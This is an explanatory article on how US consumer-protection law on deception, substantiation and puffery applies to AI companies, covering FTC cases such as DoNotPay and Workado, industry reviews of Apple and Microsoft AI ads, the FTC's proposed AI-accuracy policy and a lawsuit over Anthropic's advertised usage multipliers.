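# Should companies that build potentially dangerous AI meet the same standards of honesty about their products as other sellers?

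## What the law asks of anyone who sells a product

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make public statements about what their products do and cost, how safe they are, how the companies tested them, and what later systems might be able to do. Consumer-protection law has long governed what sellers of ordinary goods may say, and by 2026 US regulators, state attorneys general and paying customers were using that law against the leading AI developers. Courts have yet to decide most of these cases. The cases reflect a broader disagreement about whether a company whose product could be dangerous should meet the same standard of honesty as other sellers, a stricter one, or a looser one because much of what it says concerns research and the future.

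The ordinary standard of honesty for sellers developed around products such as mouthwash, tires and used cars. In the United States, its core is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without defining deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, has done most of the work of defining it.

### The test for deception

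The FTC (1983) summed up decades of decisions in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a congressional committee that lawyers still treat as the standard text. Deception in this sense has three elements:

1. There is a statement, an omission or a practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or what they do with the product.

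"Likely" sets a fairly low bar. The agency does not have to find a customer whom the seller actually fooled. The ANA (2025), a trade association of US advertisers, noted in an outline of the law that the agency also does not have to prove that anyone was injured. The seller's intentions are not part of the test, so a company that sincerely believes a false claim about its product can still deceive people in the legal sense.

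The FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement leaves, not only at whether each sentence is accurate. Listerine's label once put a claim about killing germs by the millions directly before a line about colds and sore throats. The agency held that the two together implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. A true sentence in small print does not necessarily make up for a false headline, because many reasonable people read only the headline.

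A seller can also mislead by staying silent. Someone who buys a nearly new car at close to list price will probably assume that it has not been used in a way that greatly reduced its value, and a dealer who knows otherwise must say so. But sellers do not have to disclose everything a buyer would like to know. An omission is deceptive only if it leaves uncorrected a false impression that the seller's words or the circumstances of the sale created. The FTC once rejected a proposal to require nutrition disclosures, roughly because whether an advertiser must disclose something depends on what the advertiser has claimed.

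The law judges a statement by how a reasonable consumer, meaning an ordinary member of its audience, would understand it. In the FTC's stock example, an American baker can sell "Danish pastry" without being deceptive, even though a few people may believe that all of it comes from Denmark. Reasonable consumers need not be typical, so misleading a "significant minority" of them is enough to break the law, and that minority can be small. When the FTC prosecuted the tire maker Firestone in 1972, the company produced a survey in which 85 percent of respondents had not understood its advertising to make the claims at issue. An appeals court upheld the violation anyway (Preston and Richards, *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising*). The claims were about tire safety, where the FTC expects particular accuracy. In *On Puffery* (2019), the Harvard law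 professor Rebecca Tushnet estimates that almost any court would act once an advertisement deceives a quarter of consumers, after subtracting those who would have been confused regardless.

The FTC also considers whom an advertisement is meant for. If a company markets a cure to terminally ill people, the FTC considers how an ordinary terminally ill person would understand the claim, and such a person may be more likely than most people to believe an exaggerated promise. It judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

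The agency can usually establish materiality easily. It presumes that any express claim matters to buyers, reasoning that companies do not advertise facts they think nobody cares about. It tends to presume the same of information about cost, safety and performance.

### Evidence before the claim

A seller can break the law by making a true claim without adequate support. In the early 1970s the FTC challenged Pfizer over a sunburn product. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, Pfizer had claimed the product would anesthetize the nerves in sensitive skin, and the agency responded that a company needs a "reasonable basis" before making such a claim. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a legal commentary on the decision, emphasizes its strictest feature, that a claim without this basis is unlawful even if it is true and the product works as advertised.

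The FTC (1984) reaffirmed the rule in a policy statement on substantiation, meaning the evidence a seller must have before making an objective claim. The FTC reasoned that people take such a claim to mean both that the product does something and that the company has good grounds for saying so. If the company has no grounds, the second part is false even if the product does what the company says.

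How much evidence is enough depends partly on the advertisement. A company that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove it. Where the advertisement implies no particular level of support, the FTC weighs six considerations, known as the Pfizer factors:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
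- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to advertising for small businesses, gives the example "Two out of three doctors recommend ABC Pain Reliever." Suppose the maker asked only doctors to whom it had been sending free samples, and two thirds of them did recommend the product. Under the deception test, the claim is misleading because a reasonable reader would take "doctors" to mean doctors in general, and the maker has left out the fact that would correct this impression. The claim is express and concerns whether a medicine works, so the FTC would presume that it is material. The advertisement is therefore deceptive, and the FTC would not need to find a customer whose headache the product failed to relieve.

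Because the sentence implies a survey, the duty of substantiation requires the maker to have a reliable survey with that result before the advertisement runs. If the maker had written only that ABC relieves headaches in twenty minutes, the Pfizer factors would determine how much evidence it needed. That is a health claim about a drug, and if it is false, people who believe it may stay in pain or take too much. Experts in the field would expect controlled trials. Under the same factors, a claim that a broom lasts two years would need much less evidence.

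Finally, suppose the maker had no survey when the advertisement ran in January, but a proper survey in June confirmed the advertised figure of exactly two doctors in three. The January advertisement still broke the law, and the FTC does not let a company cure that violation by gathering proof afterwards. The FTC might well decide not to pursue the case, however, or might seek a narrower order, since it considers later evidence when choosing how to use its time.

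These rules also apply to software. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that applies the 1983 test to the answers AI systems give. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, the agency's theory is that AI companies market their systems as giving the best answer available, so a company that secretly steers answers toward some other goal misleads its customers. The company's motive is no defense, even if it is trying to obey a state law. Ordinary errors would not count as deception, though understating how often they happen could. The proposal is politically charged, since it followed an executive order and targets a Colorado statute. Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), pointed out that a policy statement creates no new legal duties; it announces how the agency means to use a test it already has.

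### Puffery, and the case of the better pizza

Sellers also make many claims that nobody could substantiate. Puffery is praise so vague or so plainly exaggerated that the law assumes nobody relies on it.

Papa John's, then the third-largest pizza chain in the United States, adopted the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." in 1995. It later ran advertisements comparing itself with its competitors, chiefly Pizza Hut, the largest chain. Papa John's claimed that it made its sauce from fresh tomatoes while the others used remanufactured paste, and that it made its dough with filtered water while the "biggest chain" used tap water. Pizza Hut did not dispute these claims, but it sued in 1998 on the ground that the differences did not affect the pizza. A jury found the slogan and the sauce and dough ads misleading, and the trial court banned the slogan and awarded Pizza Hut $467,619.75 for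 the cost of corrective advertising.

The appeals court reversed. In *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.*, Judge E. Grady Jolly (2000) described two forms of puffery: a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on it, and a claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to an opinion. "Better Pizza" and "Better Ingredients" are both puffery because nobody can measure "better", especially in a matter of taste, and joining the two phrases does not make either more measurable.

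At the end of the comparative ads about tomatoes and water, however, the slogan became a specific claim that Papa John's makes a better pizza because of these ingredients. The evidence at trial had shown no demonstrable difference in the finished sauce and no quantifiable difference in the dough. Papa John's had therefore combined accurate facts and a harmless boast into a misleading statement of fact.

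Pizza Hut still lost, because it could not show that the message was material. Its best evidence was Papa John's own market research, in which 48 percent of respondents believed that the chain had better ingredients than other national chains. But they might have formed that belief from eating the pizza rather than from the advertisements. Pizza Hut also pointed out that Papa John's executives had intended to create this belief, though the court gave their intention no weight. The FTC, however, infers materiality from evidence that a seller intended to make an implied claim, so Papa John's might have done worse if the agency had brought the case.

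### Whether buyers really ignore puffs

The usual defense of the puffery rule is that reasonable buyers ignore this kind of talk. Courts have mostly assumed this is true. Tushnet objects that they neither require nor allow evidence on the point, and cites the example of C&H Sugar. In 1977 the FTC ordered the company not to call its sugar superior without proof. In 1995 C&H persuaded the agency to relax the order because rivals could use slogans like "tastes best" and it could not. That restriction seems unlikely to have hurt C&H unless such slogans influence buyers.

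Surveys have found for decades that consumers can believe some kinds of puffery and that it can affect their view of a product. The economists Timmons, McElvaney and Lunn (2019) cite several such studies, including work by Rotfeld and Rotzoll from 1980, in *An experiment for regulatory policy on broadband speed advertising*. Experiments were rarer, so they ran one with 367 broadband customers in Ireland. Each participant chose among four fictional providers, two slow and two fast. The two providers in each pair offered the same speed, but one charged more and used a technical-sounding phrase such as "lightning fast", while the other used a plain slogan such as "great value". Twenty-one percent chose a provider that charged more for the same speed.

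That figure probably overstates the effect. Every provider in this stage had a slogan, so the result doesn't show how many people would have chosen the more expensive one anyway, through inattention. A later stage showed some participants no slogan, for comparison. An ordinary marketing phrase attached to the fastest package moved people toward faster and more expensive packages, while the technical-sounding phrase had no clear effect on average. The technical-sounding phrase seemed to attract people who had earlier chosen fast broadband and put off those who had chosen slow broadband, but the researchers had not predicted this split, so it is a less reliable finding.

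Better evidence on real purchases comes from Airbnb, the home-rental site, where hosts often reword their descriptions without changing the property. Michael Thomas, a marketing professor, studied the effect of these edits using more than 219,000 listings. The University of Missouri's *Why 'charming' matters* (2026) reports that adding words like "charming" or "cozy" raised bookings by about 0.2 percent, roughly as much as adding a factual detail. Guests showed no sign in their reviews that they regretted booking.

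Other studies suggest that puffery's effect depends on circumstances. *When Do Consumers Believe Puffery Claims?* reports two experiments that found weak effects overall and examined how much brand familiarity and repetition changed them. Alison Jing Xu and Robert Wyer found that obscure technical boasts can backfire when buyers suspect manipulation, according to the University of Illinois' *Head-scratching ad claims can alienate consumers, study finds*.

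This evidence weakens the courts' stated reason for the rule but does not clearly undermine the rule itself. People do respond slightly to puffs, but on the Airbnb evidence this seems to do them little harm. Tushnet would keep a version of the rule on the ground that some claims are too hard for a court to test. On that reasoning, a vague word should lose its protection if many people take it to mean something specific that can be checked. The FTC found, for instance, that 61 percent of consumers took general claims like "green" and "eco-friendly" to mean that a product contained recycled materials, and 27 percent took them to mean that it had no negative environmental impact. It now advises sellers not to use such words without qualification.

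It also follows that a technical term is not puffery just because buyers do not understand it. In 2008 a court called the "1080p" label on a Mitsubishi television puffery, reasoning that only engineers knew what it meant. Tushnet thinks this was plainly wrong. Buyers knew that 1080p was supposed to be good and paid for it, and anyone with the right equipment could have checked the claim.

### Who can bring a case

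The FTC can investigate a company and ask a federal court to stop a practice. It has limited staff and chooses which cases to pursue. It examines a practice closely before filing a complaint about cheap goods that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who disappoints those customers will soon lose them.

Every state also has its own consumer-protection statute against unfair or deceptive business practices. The state's attorney general enforces it, and in many states customers can also sue under it, which they cannot do under the FTC Act. Customers can also bring older claims, such as fraud and breach of warranty, which have their own requirements.

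Competitors sue under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute that Pizza Hut used. The plaintiff must show that a statement of fact about a product in interstate commerce is false or misleading, can deceive a substantial segment of buyers, is material, and has injured the plaintiff or is likely to. If the statement is literally false, a court will assume that it misled people. Beebe (2019), in *BeebeTMLaw 5.0 False Advertising Chapter*, gives the example of a commercial that misrepresented how fast a rival's resealable plastic bags leaked. If the statement is accurate but misleading, the plaintiff has to provide evidence of how consumers reacted, and Pizza Hut did not provide enough.

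Advertisers can also take complaints about one another's claims to the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body. According to the trade publication Just Food, Pizza Hut did so twice before the appeals court ruled, but failed to get the slogan changed. The FTC values such bodies but decides for itself whether to act, even when they have already approved or rejected a claim.

European law is similar. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading statements and omissions that would lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and authorities can demand evidence for factual claims. The UK kept much the same rules in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which also lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine a company without going to court first. The UK's advertising regulator, as quoted by Timmons and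 colleagues, also allows puffery, meaning obvious exaggerations that the average consumer is "unlikely to take literally". The main difference on paper is that the FTC can act on behalf of a significant minority of consumers, while European law uses the average consumer, or the average member of a vulnerable group, as its standard.

These are the general rules, and drugs, cigarettes and securities are subject to stricter ones. The US Constitution limits how far any of these rules can reach beyond commercial speech, meaning speech that promotes a sale.

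### Four questions to ask of a statement

Most disputes over a company's honesty are about whether a statement was true, whether the speaker believed it, what basis the speaker had for it, or how the audience would understand it. People often confuse these questions and call any statement they dislike a lie. The maker of ABC Pain Reliever, for example, could go wrong on any of the four.

| Kind of statement | True? | Believed? | Basis? | How the audience takes it |
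|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere forecast: "Next year's tablet will work twice as fast" | Nobody knows yet | Yes | Some | As a prediction that may fail |
| Exaggeration: "The greatest relief on earth" | Not literally, or too vague to check | Not literally | Little or none | As a boast, usually |
| Unsupported claim: "Works in twenty minutes", with no trial | Perhaps | Usually | Too little | As a fact that somebody has checked |
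| Misleading omission: "Two out of three doctors", all of whom got free samples | Yes, as far as it goes | Yes | Real but partial | As the whole story |
| Lie: "Contains no aspirin", when the maker knows that it does | No | No | Evidence against it | As a fact |

An exaggeration counts as puffery if its audience discounts it, but as deception if a significant minority takes it seriously. When a seller argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, the FTC rejected the defense. It granted that people use the word "miracle" loosely, but found that, among the seller's other inflated claims, the phrase reinforced the impression that this antenna was better than others.

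Consumer law looks first at a claim's effect on the audience, while everyday morality starts with what the speaker believes. A friend who misreads the timetable and tells you the wrong train hasn't lied. But a buyer who acts on a false claim loses the same money whether or not the seller believed it, and the seller is nearly always in a better position to check. So the law can condemn a company that most people would consider honest, such as one that sincerely repeats a claim it never tested, or one whose advertisement misleads even though every sentence in it is accurate.

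The law can also excuse a company that most people would consider dishonest. A leading treatise, which both Jolly and Tushnet quote, describes the seller's privilege as one "to lie his head off, so long as he says nothing specific". An executive who privately preferred a rival's pizza could still have printed "Better Pizza" on every box.

A seller's belief does matter legally when the seller offers an opinion. The FTC treats an opinion as deceptive if the speaker does not honestly hold it or misrepresents its basis or their own qualifications, or if listeners reasonably hear it as a statement of fact. It generally treats an expert's opinion as fact, because people are entitled to rely on experts. Predictions have some legal rules of their own, but belief matters there too. When a company says what its product will do in five years, nobody can yet check whether the statement is true. People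 can only examine whether the company believed it and what the company based it on.

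## Claims about what an AI product can do: the FTC's cases and the advertising industry's own reviews

Claims about what a product can do now are easier to judge than forecasts, because somebody can test the product. The FTC's AI cases began with such claims. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, and Lina Khan, then its chair, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

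Three of the five cases concerned an old kind of fraud that was now marketed with claims about AI. The sellers offered online shops that they said AI would help run at a large profit, and the FTC alleged that one of them, Ascend Ecom, had defrauded its customers of at least $25 million. The other two companies, DoNotPay and Rytr, sold AI software for everyday legal and writing tasks.

### A robot lawyer and a 98 percent detector

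DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It told customers they could sue for assault without hiring anyone and produce "perfectly valid legal documents" almost instantly. It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, asking only for the customer's email address.

The FTC's complaint was largely about DoNotPay's lack of evidence. The company had allegedly never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a lawyer's, and it had no lawyers on hand to judge. Under the substantiation rule, DoNotPay should have made that comparison before it advertised, so the FTC did not have to make it. The company had also promised to "replace the $200-billion-dollar legal industry". A court might well call that puffery if it stood alone, but it is easier to take seriously next to a promise of valid legal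 documents.

DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 without admitting or denying the FTC's allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC approved the final order in January 2025. It also requires the company to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay can keep selling the service, but it may not advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

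Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system had written a text. According to the FTC's official notice of the case (2025), the company claimed the tool was more than 98 percent accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, said the product "did no better than a coin toss". In independent testing, it was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content.

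The training material probably explains the gap. Workado said it had used a wide range of text, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the company had trained the detector only on academic abstracts and ChatGPT text, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025). Such a detector could do well on abstracts and still fail on a blog post, so an accuracy figure means little unless the seller says what kind of text it applies to.

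Workado paid nothing under the order that the FTC made final in August 2025. But whenever the company makes a claim about how well its detectors work, it must already have reliable evidence for the claim, and it must keep that evidence. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement and file four annual compliance reports. Each violation of a final order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

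### Weapons scanners and automated courses

A mistaken AI detector can embarrass a student or a writer, but Evolv Technologies sold scanners that were supposed to keep weapons out of schools. As people walk through, the scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of what each person is carrying (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). More than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners.

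In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. Evolv had also claimed that the scanners were faster and more accurate than metal detectors and cut labor costs by 70 percent. In October 2022 a scanner at one school reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. After school officials made the system more sensitive, the false alarm rate reached 50 percent.

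With most detectors, raising the sensitivity catches more knives but also stops more students with laptops and water bottles. Evolv advertised both high detection and few false alarms. When it introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023, it told customers that the scanners would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff.

The settlement included no fine and no admission of guilt, according to Cera and Koppelman in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*. It let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It also barred Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, false alarm rates, effect on labor costs or test results. Melissa Holyoak, a Republican commissioner, supported the complaint but not the right to cancel, in *Holyoak Concurring Dissenting Statement Regarding Evolv* (2024). Cera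 and Koppelman found a customer who planned to stay with Evolv and hoped to buy more scanners, but a customer's satisfaction is no defense to a charge of deception.

Growth Cave also made a claim about labor. It told people who wanted to sell online courses that its AI software, GrowthBox, would "automate nearly 100%" of the work. The FTC alleged that users had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and enter the messages to potential customers by hand. The agency announced in January 2026 that it had resolved the case. The proposed orders bar the defendants from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to raise revenue or otherwise become more profitable, effective or efficient. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) reads this as covering both companies that falsely say they use AI and companies that use it but exaggerate the benefit.

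Other AI cases have cost sellers more. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tools could make a website comply with accessibility guidelines, and the FTC approved judgments of more than $20 million against Click Profit and its co-defendants, partly over false claims to use advanced AI. The law firm DLA Piper counted three new cases between April 2025 and early February 2026, while Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counted more than a dozen in 2025 alone. The larger count presumably includes cases in which AI was only part of the sales pitch. Fleischaker also notes that many recent cases involve claims made to other businesses, so sellers cannot count on a more lenient standard when their customers are professionals.

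This kind of enforcement has continued after a change of government. Under Khan, the commission voted 5–0 for the DoNotPay and Evolv settlements, including both Republicans. Ferguson, who became chair in 2025, said in December of that year that AI companies "not infrequently" made "wildly inaccurate" claims about their products. However, DoNotPay, Workado, Evolv and Growth Cave are all much smaller than the leading AI developers.

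### The order the FTC took back

The FTC's case against Rytr was about what its product did, rather than anything Rytr had said about it. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a "Testimonial & Review" option. Subscribers could type in a few generic words and get unlimited detailed customer reviews, with particulars they had never supplied. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. It accused Rytr of giving other people the means to deceive, and of an unfair practice likely to fill the market with fake reviews. Three commissioners voted for the case in September 2024, while Ferguson and Holyoak voted against it. The resulting order barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose.

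In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan directing the FTC to review its AI investigations and existing orders, and to seek to change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On December 22 the agency set aside the Rytr order without a request from the company, something it appears to have done only once or twice before in twenty years, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

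The FTC now said that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. Its reasons followed Ferguson's dissent, which argued that almost any tool has illegal uses, and that outlawing one because somebody might commit fraud with it would punish honest inventors. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, Ferguson had also argued that calling a practice unfair requires proof of a substantial injury that people cannot avoid. These are serious objections to holding the maker of a general writing tool responsible for everything its customers write, but they are weaker against a feature sold specifically for writing testimonials, the only kind of service the order had covered.

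The rules on what companies say about their own products stayed the same after the reversal. In the same decision, the FTC said it would keep pursuing those who "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". It also still acts against some suppliers. Fleischaker describes recent cases in which it charged vendors that had given resellers deceptive marketing material about AI products.

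### Reviews without the force of law

The largest technology companies have faced more scrutiny of their AI advertising from the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. Competitors often bring it cases, but it began reviewing AI advertising on its own initiative. Laura Protzmann, an attorney there, told the *Wall Street Journal* that prominent product launches were exposing consumers to more promises about AI, which they often had little means of checking. Jacobs's *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Samsung revise advertising over exaggerated AI claims* describes how the four companies responded.

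Apple said on its website that its new AI features, including notifications sorted by priority, image generation and a connection to ChatGPT, were "available now". The NAD found that many of the features were still in development and that the small print did not make this clear. Apple has since released most of them in software updates, but the original claim was still wrong, because someone who bought a phone for one of those features would have had to wait for it. Apple made its promotional material clearer and withdrew an advertisement for a new ability of its voice assistant, Siri, that it had not yet released.

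Google's case concerned a video of its AI assistant, Gemini, carrying out a series of advanced tasks. The video raised questions about whether Gemini could consistently work that smoothly and quickly. Protzmann points out in *AI Washing and the Law* that a visual demonstration can exaggerate what a product does without making a false statement. Google took the video off YouTube but kept it on a company blog, with an explanation of the context and limits of what it showed.

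Microsoft advertised that its Copilot assistant made people more productive, but one difficulty was that it relied on surveys of users who said it did. Such surveys can show that most users feel more productive, but they don't measure how much work users finish or how good that work is. Microsoft now says in its advertising that the survey figures reflect users' perceptions.

The NAD also objected to Microsoft's claim that Copilot's Business Chat worked "seamlessly across all your data". It thought customers might expect to move between applications and generate documents without doing anything by hand. Microsoft disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to follow the recommendations and discontinued the web page.

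Samsung advertised a refrigerator that "automatically recognizes what's in your fridge". Its camera could identify 33 foods, and only when they were clearly visible. Samsung dropped the claim before the NAD reached a decision.

Compliance was voluntary, since the NAD's decisions do not have the force of law. But Fleischaker notes that the decisions create a public record, which regulators and customers' lawyers can later use against the company. Changing a web page is a small concession by comparison, which may be why even Microsoft complied while disagreeing. The process gets misleading claims corrected, sometimes quickly, but does nothing for people who have already bought the product. The Securities and Exchange Commission handles false claims about AI made to investors.

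### When the answers themselves might deceive

The FTC and the NAD could settle these cases by comparing the advertisement with the product. The policy statement that the FTC (2026) proposed on July 1 would also have the agency ask what a company trained its system to aim for. President Trump ordered such a statement in December 2025 to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models".

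The FTC bases its argument on the companies' advertising, which it reads as a promise to give users the best answer available. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the FTC's examples, including Anthropic's description of its chatbot Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC also cites a figure that over 90 percent of users do not check the answers, which makes hidden steering more serious.

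If a chatbot gives the wrong date for a treaty because of the limits of the technology, the error is not deception by the company. A company that advertises that 99 percent of its chatbot's answers are correct when its own tests show 85 percent has overstated the product's accuracy, much as Workado allegedly did. The FTC's new statement is aimed at a company that trains its chatbot to give a distorted account of the treaty to promote a cause, while still advertising the chatbot as accurate. The FTC's example is a developer that changes factual answers to correct what it regards as "historical injustices".

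A company could avoid liability by telling users what its system prioritizes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect, so a sentence in the terms of service would not suffice.

The basic principle makes sense apart from its politics. A chatbot that secretly favored products from companies paying its owner would mislead people who had been promised impartial advice, and few would object if the FTC acted. But the agency has offered little evidence that AI companies are secretly distorting facts for ideological reasons. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026) found that all but one of the agency's examples were hypothetical. The exception was an enforcement case over an ordinary product claim, that an AI tool could replace customer service staff.

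### Whether the FTC can judge accuracy

Some critics accept most of the FTC's legal principles but dispute how it applies them. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that AI companies are not exempt and that a good motive does not excuse deception. But when an advertisement's implied meaning is not obvious, the 1983 policy requires evidence that consumers understand it that way. The FTC also quotes the slogan "Like an expert in your pocket", but it has produced no survey showing that people take this as a promise about how a company trained its model, and Sayyed considers such phrases puffery.

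The figure on fact-checking may show that people rely on the answers, but they could do so while expecting the company to balance accuracy against safety, the law and good manners. The FTC concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives and that consumers often expect this. It also exempts some undisclosed limits, such as those imposed for cybersecurity, without explaining why they don't mislead people when a concern for "equity" would. Sayyed would apply one rule to every hidden objective, treating it as deceptive only if there is evidence that consumers expected something else and that the difference matters to them. That seems the better reading of the ordinary test. It would still allow cases, since "accurate" is a more specific promise than "expert in your pocket", and a survey could show what people take it to mean.

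The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, objects to the whole project. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), EFF and those two groups argue that there is no neutral model from which a company could depart. A language model first learns statistical patterns from a large body of text. The company then trains it further to answer questions and hold a conversation, often using people's judgments about which of several answers is better. The developer has to choose the text and decide what counts as a good answer, so every usable model reflects those choices.

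The groups argue that the First Amendment protects those choices. They ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers, with a federal agency announcing that newspapers claim to report the truth and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. They also say a later administration could use the same power against a model's output about climate science or vaccines. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, say the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

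Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is concerned only with misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. The strength of that reply would depend on the evidence in each case. The FTC could prove a mismatch without deciding any political question if a company's internal documents showed that it had trained its chatbot to ignore evidence it publicly promised to consider. But if the FTC had to judge which of the chatbot's answers about history were distorted, the comparison with newspapers would be hard to rebut. The three groups accept that the FTC has ample authority over AI companies' marketing claims.

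### Whether it can override state law

The FTC also claims that its reading of the law could displace some state laws, and its main example is Colorado's. xAI sued over the state's original AI act in April 2026, and a federal court blocked enforcement. In May, the legislature replaced the act with a version due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The FTC says the new version still raises many of the same concerns, because an AI company could be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product. The company might alter its system's answers to avoid that liability. The FTC argues that doing so without telling users would deceive them in violation of federal law, and that a state cannot require a company to break federal law.

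The weak point is "without telling users", because the FTC itself says that adequate disclosure prevents the deception. A company could therefore comply with both Colorado's law and Section 5 by telling users how following the state law affects the product. Sayyed makes this argument, which seems hard to answer within the FTC's own theory. Arnold & Porter suggests that the agency might instead argue that the state law obstructs federal policy because such changes are difficult to disclose fully. No court has ruled on either theory. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) notes that Section 5 does not expressly override any state law, and that state consumer-protection laws have long operated alongside it.

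The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, rejects the idea that obeying a state's AI law could deceive anyone. EPIC argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that a company is more likely to violate Section 5 by ignoring these laws, since they exist to protect consumers. It also points out that Congress has tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI, and argues that an agency cannot do so with a policy statement. The National Consumer Law Center disputes the FTC's premise that reducing bias in an AI system makes it less accurate, and says in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that more than a decade of research contradicts it.

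The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. The comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and the agency does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The FTC does not need a final version to sue a company that overstates its product's accuracy, as its case against Workado showed. A case about hidden steering would be new, and the FTC would have to persuade a court that users understood a company's marketing as a promise about how it trained its system.

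## A numerical claim in court: Anthropic's "5x or 20x more usage"

Anthropic is much larger than the companies in the FTC's AI cases, but it faces a similar accusation from its customers. In June 2026 Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, DC, sued the company in the federal court for the Northern District of California over a phrase on its pricing page, "5x or 20x more usage". A second subscriber, Solomon Smith, has since joined *Kahn v. Anthropic*. On November 6 a judge let the core of the case go ahead.

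The dispute is about an ordinary product claim, meaning a checkable statement about what a product is, does or costs. The issue is how much use of Claude people got for their money, not how capable Claude is or what its successors might do. A phone company that advertised "20x more data" could face much the same lawsuit.

### The plans and their two limits

When Kahn sued, Anthropic sold individuals three paid plans. Pro cost $17 to $20 a month, Max 5x cost $100 and Max 20x cost $200. All three included Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, so they differed mainly in how much people could use Claude.

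Anthropic limited that use per five-hour session and per week. A subscriber who reached the session limit had to wait for the next session. Max subscribers got five or twenty times as much usage as Pro subscribers in each session, but their weekly limits were higher than Pro's by smaller multiples.

Anthropic announced Max in April 2025 and emailed subscribers about new weekly limits around July 28. If only session limits applied before then, a Max 20x subscriber could have used Claude twenty times as much over a month. In that case, the phrase may have been accurate at first and become misleading only because Anthropic kept using it after adding the weekly limits.

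### What the multipliers came to over a week

The plaintiffs' main evidence is the July 2025 emails in which Anthropic estimated how many hours a week most subscribers could use particular models. Each subscriber received only the email for their own plan, so nobody could compare the plans from a single email. *Kahn v Anthropic PBC COMPLAINT* (2026) puts the figures side by side.

For Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models of the time, Anthropic told Pro subscribers to expect 40 to 80 hours of use a week, Max 5x subscribers 140 to 280, and Max 20x subscribers 240 to 480. (Some of these figures exceed the 168 hours in a week, presumably because people can run several copies of Claude Code at once.) At both ends of the ranges, the Max 5x figure is 3.5 times the Pro figure, and the Max 20x figure is 6 times the Pro figure.

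The effect on price is easiest to see in the monthly price per unit of usage, where one unit is Pro's weekly allowance.

| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly hours of Sonnet 4 | Multiple of Pro's weekly usage | Monthly price per unit | Price per unit if the advertised multiplier held all week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 40–80 | 1 | $20 | $20 |
| Max 5x | $100 | 140–280 | 3.5 | about $29 | $20 |
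| Max 20x | $200 | 240–480 | 6 | about $33 | $10 |

Max 20x would have given a large bulk discount if the multipliers had held all week, and Anthropic's checkout page showed "Save 50%" beside that plan. But according to the emailed figures, each unit of weekly usage cost about 17 percent more on Max 20x than on Max 5x.

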